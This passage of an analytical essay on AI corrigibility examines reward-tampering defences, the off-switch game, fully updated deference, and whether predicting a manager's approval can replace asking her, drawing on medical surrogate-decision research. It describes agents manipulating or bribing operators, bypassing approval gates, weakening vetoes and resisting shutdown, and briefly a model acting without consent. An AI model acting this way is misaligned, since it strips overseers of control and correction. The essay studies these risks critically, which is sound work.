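They prove that as *β* approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models approaches 1. This assumes that the harmful models need more memory, and the proof sets no limit on how long settling takes. No one can run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. A later paper on the design, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), compares it to minimax, an idealised game-playing method that is also impractical but came before AlphaZero, a strong game-playing program.

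BoMAI still has an incentive to manipulate the operator inside the room, because it gains from a convincing answer whether or not the answer is correct. Cohen and colleagues expect people to fix this by trial and error, since a deceived operator is not a catastrophe. They also consider blackmail, and point out that the operator can defeat a threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

A bribe seems harder to dismiss. If the agent offers a profitable stock tip in return for high ratings, the operator wants to act on it after leaving, and the agent has no incentive to make sure the tip is sound or harmless. Cohen and colleagues include the operator to help the agent learn tasks no program can score, such as constructing good arguments, rather than to serve as a safeguard.

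### What stays profitable

The methods differ in which kinds of interference they make unprofitable and in what they cost:

| Method | Spoofing | Capture | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | Unprofitable if it raises all ratings equally | Unprofitable only if it raises all ratings equally | Little reward lost in the apple game, but noisier ratings and harder questions for the approver |
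| Planning with the current reward function | Rewriting the function is unprofitable, but forging its inputs may still pay | Unprofitable if the function is a frozen model of the person | The agent keeps the current function's mistakes |
| Path-specific objectives | Unprofitable if designers treat the rating process as delicate | Unprofitable if they treat the person's standards as delicate, but side effects remain | Little accuracy lost in a simulation |
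| MONA | Unprofitable if it takes several steps | Unprofitable if it takes several steps | No strategies that the overseer can't appreciate in advance |
| BoMAI | Unprofitable if it relies on events outside the room | Still profitable | Far too much computation to run |

MONA is the only one of the five methods that its developers tested on a large language model, and those tests used only two-step tasks.

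These methods change what an agent gains from an answer but don't check who gave it, so an agent can still gain by simulating a person's input. In the decoupled approval and MONA experiments, approval came from a neural network, copies of Gemini and a calculated value function rather than from people. The experiments therefore show how training responds to approval of a given quality, but not whether people can provide approval of that quality.

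An unwanted behaviour can also earn approval without any interference. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examines this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots on people's preferences. If a model's better answers also tend to promote a certain brand, people who reward the quality reinforce the promotion too. This can happen even if the model hasn't detected that it is in training and nobody has poisoned the data. Decoupled approval would probably not help, since the promotion is part of the answer being judged. MONA would also reward the promotion, because it takes only one step to carry out.

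## When asking a person is worth more than predicting the answer

Removing an agent's incentive to interfere with a person's input doesn't give it a reason to ask for that input. If the storage agent expects the manager to approve a deletion, asking takes up her time and may seem to add nothing. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an agent that only wants the best for a person should still let her decide.

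### The off-switch game

A robot is considering one action. It can act without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Write *u* for what the action is worth to her, and count stopping as 0. The robot wants her to get as much value as possible, but it doesn't know *u* and has only probabilities for its possible values. She does know *u*. If she is perfectly rational, she lets the robot go ahead exactly when *u* is at least 0. The robot's prospects are then

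- max(E[*u*], 0) if it decides alone,
- E[max(*u*, 0)] if it asks,

where E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. A robot that decides alone has to make one choice for all the cases it can't tell apart, whereas the person chooses separately in each case.

If asking itself loses no utility, it is never worse than acting or stopping without asking. max(*u*, 0) is always at least *u* and at least 0, so its average is at least the larger of E[*u*] and 0. The robot gains the average harm that the person prevents, compared with acting, or the average benefit that she allows, compared with stopping. Both gains are positive whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or hurt, so asking is then strictly better, even if the robot is almost sure of her answer.

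### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Suppose that 97 per cent of the databases that look unused really are, and that deleting one of these saves the company 10. The other 3 per cent have a rare but vital use, such as the accountants' yearly visit, and deleting one of those costs the company 1,000. The agent can't tell the two kinds apart, but the manager can.

- Acting is worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 1,000 = −20.3 per request.
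- Stopping is worth 0.
- Asking is worth 0.97 × 10 = 9.7.

A model that always predicts "she will approve" is right 97 per cent of the time, but an agent that follows it loses 20.3 per request. Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, but one wrong deletion here cancels the savings from a hundred correct ones.

The approval rate doesn't show what asking is worth either. Another manager might approve 97 per cent of requests at random. Asking her is worth 0.97 × (−20.3), or about −19.7, even though she has the same approval rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person's answer has no connection to *u*, waiting for it is never better than the better of acting and stopping.

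A better model would reduce the value of asking. If it spotted 95 per cent of the harmful deletions and never blocked a good one, following it would be worth 9.7 − 0.05 × 30 = 8.2, and the manager's answer would add only 1.5. Asking is worth more than predicting to the extent that she knows something the model doesn't. (This counts only the information in her answer. She may also have a right to decide, whatever the agent knows.)

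### Mistakes and the cost of a question

Now let the manager miss some of the harmful deletions. If she catches a share *c* of them and still approves all the good ones, asking is worth

9.7 − 30 × (1 − *c*).

Suppose the reviewer catches only 13.6 per cent, though experiments would have to show how many real reviewers catch. Asking her is then worth about −16.2, which is a little better than acting without her but much worse than leaving the databases alone. She has to catch about 68 per cent before asking her is better than leaving them alone.

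Questions also cost something, if only her time. The agent should ask if the cost is below what her answer adds to its best alternative. With harm in 3 per cent of cases, the best alternative is to stop. If harm were rarer, in 0.5 per cent of cases, acting alone would be worth 4.95 and would become the best alternative. The break-even costs are:

| Harmful deletions she catches | Break-even cost if 3% are harmful | Break-even cost if 0.5% are harmful |
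|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 50% | Not worth asking | 2.5 |
| 13.6% | Not worth asking | 0.7 |

Asking a poor reviewer helps when the agent would otherwise go ahead with the deletion, provided that asking her costs little. When the agent would otherwise do nothing, as in the 3 per cent case, asking her leaves the company worse off, because the harmful deletions she lets through cost more than the good ones save.

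The manager may also reject good requests, which gives a confident agent a reason to bypass her. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant considering an expensive hotel for its user Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she would turn down the worst tenth of cases.

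Now suppose that her answer is wrong with probability *ε*, in either direction, because she might misspeak, lie or deceive herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41*ε*, so Rob does better to book without asking once *ε* exceeds about 1.2 per cent. This threshold depends on how confident Rob is about the value of the booking. If he instead thought that the value lay anywhere between −40 and 60, asking would be worth 18 against 10 for booking, and her error rate would have to reach about 31 per cent before he did better to book without asking.

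Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that human error can end deference. In their model, the person's mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. If the robot's estimate of *u* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the gain from asking is

Δ = *σ*² × E[*π*′(*u*)] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*).

Here *π*(*u*) is the probability that the person allows the action, and *π*′(*u*) is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is unsure and her answers track what is good for her. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

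Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives noisy evidence about a person's preferences. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched that evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to ask but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

Neth draws the harsher conclusion that once answers can mislead, a robot's deference depends on the probabilities it starts with, and getting those right is presumably as hard as writing down the right goal. This weakens much of the appeal of the off-switch game, which was that designers wouldn't need to write down the goal because a robot with a rough idea of it would defer.

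The error also makes deferring to Alice different from learning from her, although the original result treats them as the same. Deferring means doing whatever she answers, while learning means hearing her answer and then choosing. A theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 shows that free information never makes a decision worse on average, as long as the decision-maker maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Rob meets those conditions and loses nothing by listening, but still shouldn't defer. With an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob books the hotel whatever Alice says. An approval gate therefore has to make the answer binding, because an agent with an interest in hearing it won't necessarily obey it.

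The conditions of Good's theorem may also fail. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so Neth expects real systems only to approximate it, and an agent that doubts its own updating can rationally turn down free information. Another condition is that learning doesn't change anyone's preferences. If Rob's proposal can change what Alice wants, Rob may have a reason to capture her by making her easier to please.

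### More than one round

The off-switch game belongs to a family of games called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). It ends after a single decision, so a robot that accepts shutdown gives up no later opportunities. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the game to 100 rounds with two possible actions. If the robot proposes one action and the person tells it to shut down, the robot learns that this action is bad. But the other action might be good, and 99 rounds remain, so an optimal robot stays on, skips a turn and proposes the other action.

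Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the person a third answer, "wait". She would say "wait" if she wanted to hear the other proposal, so the robot can infer from "off" that nothing it could offer is worth having. The details of an approval form can therefore affect whether an agent has a reason to obey the answer. A manager who can only approve or reject can't tell the agent whether to drop one deletion or the whole clean-up.

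Longer plans are also harder to judge, so the person makes more mistakes. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but then the number of questions grows with the task's length. An assistant that checked before it picked up each mug would be nearly useless, and an optimal one would skip some questions. One commenter on the post doubts that small steps are safe to judge, because nobody could assess an internet message by approving its individual bits.

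These failures are fairly mild. Freedman and Gleave point out that their disobedient robots typically pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the person has just rejected.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person has all the relevant information the robot has, but an agent that has just read a million lines of logs has a lot of information its manager lacks. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave each side only partial information and found that even an AI that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human sometimes does best to act without consulting her.

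In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has code for the job, which is equally likely to be old or new, and only the AI knows which. Running it pays both of them the same amount:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
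| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks. On version 1.0 the human faces an even chance of +3 or −5, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, so she agrees. Half the time they get nothing and half the time they average 2, so their overall average is 1.

Now suppose the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The human answers as before. They collect +3 and −1 from the old code and 0 and +5 from the new, an average of 7/4. This is the best they can do, and it requires the AI to bypass her half the time. If the AI always asks, they lose the 3 points from old code on version 1.0, because her refusal has to cover the dangerous code as well.

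The problem would disappear if the AI could tell her which code it had. She would then approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, some optimal strategy has it always ask. If instead the human can tell the AI everything she has observed, some optimal strategy has it never ask.

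Partial communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can make the AI ask less often. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the AI one more message to send changes its best strategy from always asking to almost never asking. Giving the human better information can also reduce asking. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI should always ask if the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see all of it, the AI should ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, because they can now avoid the one disastrous combination and run the code in every other case.

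If a human ignores what she could learn from the question itself, extra information can lower the joint payoff, so the AI may gain by choosing the less informative view for her. Even an AI with no selfish aim would then have a reason to control what its approver sees.

*Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, an earlier version of the paper, gives a reason to object even if the AI bypasses the human only when this raises her payoff. The payoff in the model may not represent everything she cares about. The analysis also assumes that asking does not itself reduce the payoff, that there is a single round and that the human is rational, and it does not establish how often such cases arise in practice. Still, the mechanism seems realistic. An approval screen lets two parties who know different things exchange only a little information, and a designer can't assume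 that letting them exchange slightly more will give the agent more reason to ask.

### Fully updated deference

Every answer teaches the agent something about the person, so it has less to gain from the next question. Once it knows *u*, E[max(*u*, 0)] and max(E[*u*], 0) are equal, so asking adds nothing. If asking takes any time or effort, or the person might wrongly refuse a good action, asking becomes worse than acting. Even if the agent is still uncertain, it does best to act on its average estimate when no question could reduce that uncertainty. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

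This objection applies to a whole programme of research on what are now called assistance games. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates the programme's three principles: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley developed the approach partly in the hope of making AI corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction or shutdown.

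The objection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that has learned a badly distorted version of what people want. It thinks they want the universe full of blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts on blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, which leaves two theories with equal odds. Measured by its own idea of what people want, its options look like this:

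- It can bet on one theory, or make half of each, and expect half of the possible value.
- It can let the programmer switch it off, and expect whatever share *r* people would achieve by themselves.
- It can avoid the switch, find out which theory is right, and then get nearly all of the value.

Shutdown is better than guessing if *r* is above one half, and a much smaller *r* is enough when more theories remain. This is the argument for deference. But shutdown is better than learning the answer first only if people would do better than an AI that knew the answer. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

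Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reaches the same division by considering when an agent has a reason to weaken a human veto. If an agent treats its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in an override, a veto can only lower its expected success, so it has a reason to weaken the veto if doing so takes little enough effort. This applies even to an agent that correctly aims at human welfare, because making a veto less likely need not harm anyone. If the agent is uncertain about its goal, the incentive reverses, provided that people answer rationally enough. As the agent learns, it becomes more certain of its goal, and its incentive shifts back towards weakening the veto.

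An agent that knows someone's preferences can still lack relevant facts. It could know exactly how much the manager values the accounts and not know that they are in this database. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point in a footnote, and Clark likewise counts an agent as settled only if it sees no use in having its own errors in execution corrected. For ordinary work, asking questions therefore probably remains worthwhile long after an agent has stopped learning about people's values.

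### What uncertainty can supply

In replies quoted in the 2022 post, Russell argues that the paperclip AI can become certain of something terrible only if its designers initially gave the truth a probability of zero, which they should never do. An AI with broader starting assumptions would act cautiously and ask permission while it still had something to learn. It would also have a reason to ask before continuing to observe, unless observing were sure to be harmless. If its final estimate were slightly off and people got only 99.9 per cent of the possible value, they would still probably do far better than they could unaided.

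Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He also thinks that any rule people can now write for learning human values would settle far from the truth, with disastrous results. According to the post, Russell's argument works unless an AI could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what people want, in which case Yudkowsky's does.

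Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doesn't think the problem is a compelling objection. Devoted parents don't act on an enraged toddler's wish that they were dead, and Shah sees nothing wrong with an AI overruling people in the same way, as long as it really has learned what they want. He would also expect it to be patient. An AI with a billion years ahead of it could sensibly spend a thousand of them learning one fact about human values, if that had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the result. His own doubts are about engineering, because current methods search for a program that performs well in training and give designers no direct way to make it reason with explicit uncertainty about human values. A small error in how it interprets human behaviour might also leave little margin for safety, though he thinks it would be hard for an AI to miss that people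 don't want to be murdered.

Paul Christiano argues that uncertainty gives an AI a reason to ask while it still doesn't know what people want, which is useful if full knowledge is a long way off, or as a stopgap. But he says designers still need a learning method that would reach the right answer given unlimited data. Many researchers wanted corrigibility because they doubted that they could find such a method, and they hoped that an AI with the wrong values would at least let people fix it.

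Christiano's division seems right, and it fits the storage agent. Early on, the agent has good reason to ask the manager which databases matter. After 10,000 answers it has much less reason, and if it has drawn the wrong lesson from them, its confidence makes it less likely to ask just when she most needs to correct it. The gate would still hold back the deletion, but the agent would now see the gate as an obstacle and have a motive to bypass it or fake an approval.

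The off-switch result also assumes an AI that is already trying to maximise a person's utility, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a difficult open problem. That paper instead proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds on the partially observable game but ranks several objectives in strict order of priority, and proves that the resulting agent is corrigible without needing to be uncertain about anyone's preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) doesn't try to learn preferences, and studies when to call on limited human oversight. In these designs, learning to predict its manager perfectly wouldn't remove an agent's reason to accept her correction.

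## Whether an accurate prediction can replace a person's decision

If a model predicted the manager perfectly, the agent would learn nothing new from her answers. A short argument that the agent would then not need her appears in a comment thread on the Alignment Forum. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people will probably have to keep confirming that AI systems act in accordance with human values. A commenter they address as Charlie disagreed.

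### The replacement argument

Bridgers and colleagues imagined people and an AI drawing up a constitution, a set of principles for the AI to follow. People debate a series of questions, and the AI turns their answers into a draft, which they review and criticise. Charlie replied that a reviewing committee is a physical system, so an AI that is good at predicting physical systems could predict what the committee would say about a given proposal at a given time and treat that as the feedback. If the prediction were accurate, the committee would not need to meet. Charlie added that human control in the physical world is more open to manipulation than control inside the AI's own decision-making.

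The argument needs four premises, of which Charlie leaves the third unstated:

1. A committee's verdict depends on the state of a physical system and on the proposal put to it.
2. An AI can predict that verdict accurately.
3. The verdict is all that the meeting contributes.
4. A live committee is easier to manipulate than a prediction of it.

It follows that the AI can skip the meeting, and that skipping it is safer.

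This argument is better than it may look. People's values still matter, since the AI does whatever the committee would have told it to do. A predicted committee also has advantages over a real one, because it could rule on every decision, at any hour, and consider the same proposal in ten wordings. As Charlie says, people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes disown an answer later. Comparing the predictions for each wording could show which verdicts depend on it.

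Premise 1 seems safe, but it raises a problem for premise 2, because a verdict also depends on what the members find out before they reach it. If the agent asks the manager about the database, she might phone the accountants before answering. Even a perfect model of her mind couldn't predict her answer without also predicting what they would tell her, and an agent that already knew what they would say would hardly need a model of the manager. Prediction is therefore hardest when the person would need to learn something new before deciding, which is also when asking them is most useful.

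### Checking the prediction

Bridgers and colleagues asked Charlie how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. They answered that people would have to evaluate what the AI had learned. If it did well, human input could become more limited, but it couldn't stop, because values change and the system might drift. They concede a good deal to Charlie here, especially as they were mainly defending human involvement in training, evaluation and monitoring, not in every decision a deployed system makes.

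To be reasonably confident that the model is wrong less than once in 1,000 requests, the company needs to compare its predictions with the manager's real answers on about 3,000 randomly chosen requests and find no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate is *r*, the chance of finding none in *n* requests is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 3/*n*. This check provides little evidence about kinds of request that weren't in the sample.

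They also go out of date. Once the model takes over completely, the manager stops producing answers to compare with the model's, so the log won't show whether her priorities have changed. If she still answers 200 of the 10,000 requests each month, and the disagreement rate rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, she will see about two disagreements a month instead of one every five months. She could eventually notice the increase, but in each of those months the model will have decided about 98 other requests wrongly.

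A predictor can also have a high rate of agreement and still be useless, like the model that always expected the manager to approve. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a study of 200 patients and their surrogates, the people who would decide for them if they couldn't. Each surrogate guessed whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 96 per cent guessed correctly. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. Because an approval gate exists to let the manager refuse, a company that tests a model of her decisions should count how many of her refusals it predicts.

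Bridgers and colleagues also reply that people are by definition the source of information about human values, because something is a human value only if people actually hold it. Charlie agrees, but the point doesn't refute the argument by itself, because a prediction can be useful without being the source of the facts it predicts, as weather forecasts are.

An accurate prediction is a weaker substitute for a person's decision when she has not yet made up her mind. Faced with a new kind of request, a manager may have no view until she thinks about it, and on a close call she might decide either way depending on who she talked to that morning. Either answer would be equally hers, and her actual decision settles which one stands. A model could predict that she would say "yes" in 60 per cent of plausible circumstances, but to turn that into a verdict, somebody has to choose which circumstances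 count, and the manager has not made that choice.

Charlie's preferred remedy is to learn a notion of human values that is robust to people's inconsistency and disagreement. That may be the right research goal, but there are many ways to smooth out inconsistent answers, and they won't all lead to the same conclusion about the database. Charlie accepts that any reduction of moral questions to predictions of behaviour would have to be philosophically satisfying, presumably to some people who have considered it.

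### Whether a prediction is harder to manipulate

Charlie is right that using a prediction in place of a person's decision prevents several forms of manipulation, such as bribing the person, threatening their family or wearing them down with many trivial requests.

An accurate prediction of a person's decision includes the mistakes she would make if misled. If a request describes the live database as an empty test copy, the real manager approves it, so an accurate model predicts that she will. Using the prediction instead of asking her removes pressure on her from outside the request, but a request that would mislead her still gets approved.

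Designers could instead have the model predict what she would say if she knew all the facts. That would help, but when the model predicts "no" and the real manager says "yes", either the model is wrong or she was misled, and her answer alone no longer shows which. Premises 2 and 4 are therefore in tension, because a prediction that departs further from the real committee keeps fewer of its weaknesses but is harder to check.

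The prediction is also part of the system that the committee was supposed to check. Bridgers and colleagues warn that an AI could predict human values perfectly and still learn to deceive, or behave differently once deployed. Such a system could correctly predict a "no" and ignore it. If the deletion requires a manager's click, she can stop it even if the agent ignores her wishes, but a prediction that she would refuse stops it only if the agent acts on that prediction.

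They are also reluctant to let an AI assume it knows best and ignore human disagreement, though they allow that safety may make this appropriate in some settings. They accept that human control has its own risks.

### Four things a prediction might be about

Whether a prediction is accurate depends on what it is supposed to predict. For the manager and the database there are at least four candidates:

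| Target | In the database case | What would test a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| What she would click now | She is busy and would press "approve" | Her clicks |
| What she would say after reflection | She would remember the accountants and refuse | Her answers when she has time and the facts |
| What is good for her | Keeping records that the company will need | How things turn out, given some view of what counts as good |
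| What she has a right to decide | Whether to delete the database, wisely or not | Nothing, because this is a matter of who has authority |

A model trained on the approval log learns to predict what she would click. This is the easiest prediction to check but the least valuable, because the log includes every click she made while tired or hurried. Her considered answer is a better guide. Bridgers and colleagues use a similar standard when they ask whether people would endorse an action under the best conditions. But considered answers take much more effort to collect, so there will be far fewer of them to test a model on. What is good for her may differ from both, because people can reflect carefully and still choose badly.

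The argument for replacing a person's decision with a prediction is persuasive partly because it conflates different things that can be predicted. The evidence of accuracy usually concerns clicks or survey answers, but showing that a committee doesn't need to meet would require accurately predicting what it would conclude at its best.

The right to decide is different in kind from a fact about what the person would say. A pollster who could forecast every vote perfectly would still have no right to fill in the ballots. Premise 3 fails if the manager's approval is partly like a vote, in that it changes what the agent is permitted to do as well as informing the agent.

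### Hypothetical consent

This problem also arises in arguments about the social contract. John Rawls proposed in 1971 that the principles of justice are those people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In one of his examples, a man who doesn't know the value of his painting would have sold it cheaply on Monday if anyone had asked. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody can force him to sell it at the low price on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to it on Monday.

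Dworkin thought hypothetical agreement can draw attention to good reasons for a principle, but that those reasons are then what justify it, and the imagined agreement adds nothing to them. Likewise, an accurate prediction that the manager would approve the deletion is evidence that the deletion is sensible, but not permission to carry it out.

If the manager approved the deletion and something goes wrong, the company can ask her to account for it. If a model only predicted that she would approve, she can fairly say that she never decided anything, however accurate the model was. Her actual decision also matters when she is being unreasonable. Her real "no" stops a harmless deletion, while a predicted "no" gives the agent only her likely reason, which it may judge to be poor. OpenAI's research model did roughly this with the owner of the test currency, reasoning about harm when it needed consent.

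Someone who thinks an accurate prediction can replace a person's decision can reply that hypothetical consent sometimes seems to justify action. A surgeon operates on an unconscious stranger partly because the stranger would surely agree, and hardly anyone objects. People in medicine have thought about such cases for decades, and have recently had to consider whether a machine should make the prediction.

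### Predicting what patients would want

When a patient can't make her own decisions, doctors in many countries ask a surrogate, usually a relative, to choose what she would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. Surrogates meet this standard only moderately well. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) drew on 16 studies in which 2,595 patients said what they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates tried to guess their answers. The surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a median accuracy of 71 per cent, with a range of 33 to 100 per cent. However,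 in one small study it covers, surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes guessed more accurately.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. This can be true even if they are right two times in three, because when most patients and most surrogates give the same answer, they will often agree by chance. In the stroke study, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5 per cent of the time over four scenarios. They scored between −0.02 and 0.18 on a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

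Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates' predictions with those of a rule that used no information about the individual patient. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent.

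In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a proposal for a Patient Preference Predictor, which would use a survey of many people to estimate a patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, gender and religion. Funer and Hempeler (2026) write in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that Rid and Wendler envisaged three possible roles for it: an aid to discussion, a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects, and a strong default that only compelling reasons can override.

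Critics objected that what similar people want is the wrong kind of evidence for what a patient wants, even if it predicts her choice accurately. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review of the debate, compares this with the legal problem of "naked statistical evidence", since a court can't reach a verdict on correlations alone. A patient might also object if somebody made the right choice for reasons she doesn't share.

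*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responded by proposing a version that further trains a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires. Doctors and relatives could question the resulting "digital psychological twin". It might cite an email in which the patient said she would never want to live in a certain condition, and the family could then weigh that reason for themselves.

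Evidence on how well machines predict people's choices is mixed. Starke and Jox, who had criticised the personalised proposal, later built the first predictor based on machine learning with colleagues. It used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports that it was right up to 70.6 per cent of the time and did better than the participants' partners. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a reply to critics by Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, also cites a study in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks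 later.

Other results are less encouraging about predicting individuals. Toubia (2025) found that digital twins capture some relative differences among people but not yet the unique judgments of a specific person. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could learn a person's moral choices from 20 examples, and reports little or no systematic improvement from the examples. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 answers predicted the person's other choices about 82 per cent of the time, so the examples contained information that the language models failed to use. Better models may well use it, so it would be unwise to base the case against replacing a person's decision on this failure.

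Annoni (2024) argues in *It is not about autonomy* that giving a patient the "right" treatment isn't the same as respecting the patient's autonomy, and would justify predictors of patients' preferences by other benefits, such as relieving the burden on relatives. Funer and Hempeler draw on Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who held that an advance directive, a document recording a patient's wishes ahead of time, is "performative, not merely evidentiary". The patient makes a decision by signing it, as a person does by promising or voting. Funer and Hempeler therefore rank a wish the patient expressed above one that others infer, however accurate the inference. They consider what would benefit her most only when nobody knows what she wanted. They note that defenders of predictors accept this order.

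### When the person can be asked

Predictors are meant for patients who can't answer, so the alternative is a relative's guess, which is right about two times in three. The storage agent's manager is at her desk, so the alternative to predicting her answer is asking her. The argument that a machine guesses better than a spouse therefore doesn't apply to her case.

In the medical debate, the philosopher Schwan asked whether a predictor should aim at the choice a patient would actually make or the choice that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues prefer her values. If a morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse a drip, they say, doctors shouldn't withhold it when she is unconscious. But she might instead be awake, competent and refusing the needle. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* states the usual rule that doctors should be guided by the wishes of an adult who has capacity, and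 that substituted judgment begins once capacity is lost. The same prediction about her deeper values, equally accurate in both cases, could therefore support treating her while she is unconscious without licensing doctors to override her refusal while she is awake. Something other than accuracy must explain the difference, and the obvious candidate is that she can decide for herself when she is awake.

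Predictions are also easier to test when the person can be asked. Earp and colleagues explain that nobody can fully validate a prediction about an incapacitated patient, because she can't confirm it, she may die, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. They recommend testing predictors on competent people with hypothetical scenarios. This is the best method available, but it measures what people say, which may not reflect the deeper values the predictor is supposed to find. None of these obstacles applies to a manager who answers requests every day, but predictions are also least needed in that case, because the system can ask the manager.

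Some of the medical thinking does apply here. An advance directive resembles a standing rule that the manager writes herself, such as "delete anything untouched for two years, except finance data". Both record a decision the person made, but both can stop matching what that person wants. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30 per cent of patients change their wishes about end-of-life care unpredictably. This is a reason for the manager to review her rules, but not to prefer a model of her, because the model couldn't predict such changes either.

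She will also sometimes be on a flight when a decision can't wait. She can't be consulted then, just as the patient can't, and acting on a good prediction may be the best anyone can do. It would be sensible to prefer actions she can still reverse when she lands. This is easy for the database, because postponing a deletion does little harm.

Predictions can also help a person decide. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that a predictor could fill in a draft advance directive for the patient to correct and approve while she still can. A related project at the National University of Singapore is meant to help people apply their values to real decisions over time. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early prototype. A storage agent could similarly show the manager its forecast and the reasons for it.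 She would still make the final choice, though a draft answer may well influence it.

People seem to want a predictor to help with the decision while a person stays in charge of it. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 surrogates, people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one liked the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that the surrogate should determine how the decision gets made.

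Wanting to be asked before a decision is made is a preference about process, and Earp and colleagues would have their predictor estimate such preferences along with the choice of treatment. This has an odd result for the replacement argument, because an agent that follows an accurate predictor does not need to treat the prediction as consent. If the model predicts that a manager wants to be asked before anyone deletes a database, the agent has to ask her. If it predicts that she would rather not be bothered, the agent can ask her once whether that is true, and her answer gives it real permission to rely on afterwards.

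The analogy with patients is weaker in one way that favours replacement. A patient has a right to decide about her own body that nobody else can give away, whereas the manager approves deletions on behalf of a company, which can reassign that job to someone else or to a model. If the company knowingly lets a model approve deletions, it wrongs nobody by not consulting her, but it no longer requires human input and can't count a human check among its safeguards. It would be wrong for the agent to make that change on its own because it has become good at predicting her decisions.

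### An agent that cited its own accuracy

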